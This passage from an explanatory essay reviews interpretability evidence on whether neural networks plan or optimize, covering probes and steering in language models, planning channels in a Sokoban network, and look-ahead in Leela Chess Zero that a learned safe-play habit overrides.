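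The intervention results are weaker evidence. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. A map can be decoded from those positions, but nobody has shown that the model uses it to choose its moves. Gemma has the opposite gap, since a value inside it does affect its choices but there is no demonstration that it models their consequences.

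### Plans that a Sokoban network uses

Game-playing networks provide much better evidence of planning. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planner or model of the game.

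The researchers used probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the network began with a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route was blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its decoded plans became more accurate.

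To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares of the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one, so the network had to fill in the rest of the long route itself. It took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random directions of similar size. Redirecting a box was harder, with success rates of 56–81%, compared with 4–32% for random directions.

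In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a closely related network builds its plans. They identified 59 channels, or layers of numbers over the grid, that hold future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of planning channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41%.

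The connections between the planning channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of what actions lead to. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, a negative number spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route take over. If two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers understood this process well enough to improve it. By making the connections 1.4 times as strong, they got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

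This network predicts where actions lead and uses the predictions to act, but its ends are fixed. It can plan around a new wall, but there is no way to tell it that one of the targets has become worthless, so it can't be given the devaluation test used on rats. Still, it shows that training on rewards can produce real planning.

### Look-ahead in chess, and a habit that overrides it

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. They used puzzles that a weaker network couldn't solve, and changed each board slightly in a way that greatly affected Leela's output but had little effect on the weaker network's. Then they copied Leela's internal activity on the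 changed board into its processing of the original, one square at a time.

In the layer the researchers highlight, the square where Leela would move after the opponent's reply mattered far more than most. Copying it typically cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The log-odds fell by 1.88 on average, compared with 0.55 for the most influential of the ordinary squares. The researchers also found a single connection, out of about 1.5 million, that carries information from that square back to the first move. In more than a tenth of puzzles, cutting this connection had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 18%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this depends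 heavily on the position.

Leela can look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move Leela ranked highest after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, and Leela found the rest of the winning line once it was given the first move. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela mostly played a quiet move instead.

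The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose. So Leela had looked ahead to the better outcome and represented it as better, but played a different move. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the look-ahead.

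Playing safe may help Leela win on average, as take-the-best can help an agent reach its goal, and the last layer does help Leela on puzzles it solves. But anyone who predicted Leela's moves from its values and its look-ahead would be wrong in all of these positions. Similarly, finding the parts of an optimizer in a language model would not show how often those parts determine what the model does.

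### Good performance from many small rules

Other networks do well without anything like a plan. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. To add 68 and 94, for example, a network might use one rule that a number from 65 to 69 plus a number from 90 to 95 lies between 155 and 164, and another that final digits of 8 and 4 give a final digit of 2. Only 162 satisfies both rules, so the network gets the right answer without carrying a digit.

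Such rules can go unnoticed until someone tests an example where they fail. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implies another partly by checking whether the first contains all the words of the second. By that rule, "The doctor thanked the nurse" implies "The nurse thanked the doctor". According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), a network that plays the board game Othello contains a representation of the board but also relies on a variety of brittle rules.

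A preference could work the same way. One rule might lower an outcome's score if anyone dies, another might raise it if a disease is cured, and the total could lie along a single direction. A probe would read the total accurately, and steering along that direction would change the choices, as in Gemma.

### What would count for or against optimization

Researchers could use the red and blue tools from the devaluation test to check whether steering affects the model's choices through their learned consequences. If the model has learned that red sends vaccines, raising the value of vaccines inside it while it reads about the clinic should make it use red more. If researchers then swap what the tools do and let the model learn the change, the same steering should make it use blue more. Steering that only made the word "vaccines" more attractive would favour neither tool, since their labels don't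 mention vaccines.

The other findings need different additions. In the table, each addition concerns the system that the researchers studied.

| Finding | Would count for optimization if | Would count against it if |
|---|---|---|
| Probes read fitted utilities (Mazeika and colleagues) | The reading for hard work fell once the model learned that hard work no longer led to promotion | The reading followed the tone of a description when tone and outcome conflicted |
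| A vector steers task choices (Gilg and colleagues) | Raising the value of an outcome favoured whichever action led to it | Steering worked only on the words of the options |
| Maps and plans are readable (Arghal and colleagues) | Moving the goal on the internal map changed the route | The route stayed the same after researchers had changed every copy of the map |
| A Sokoban network uses its plans (Bush and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues) | A network that could learn the worth of each target stopped planning for worthless ones | It kept planning for them |
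| Leela looks ahead (Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues) | Look-ahead usually decided the move when it conflicted with a habit | The habit usually won |

One of the last two columns is harder to fill than the other. A successful intervention shows that a part exists and has an effect, but a failed search may only mean researchers looked in the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues' agent navigated better than its decoded map would have allowed, and Gemma kept making the same choices without its preference vector.
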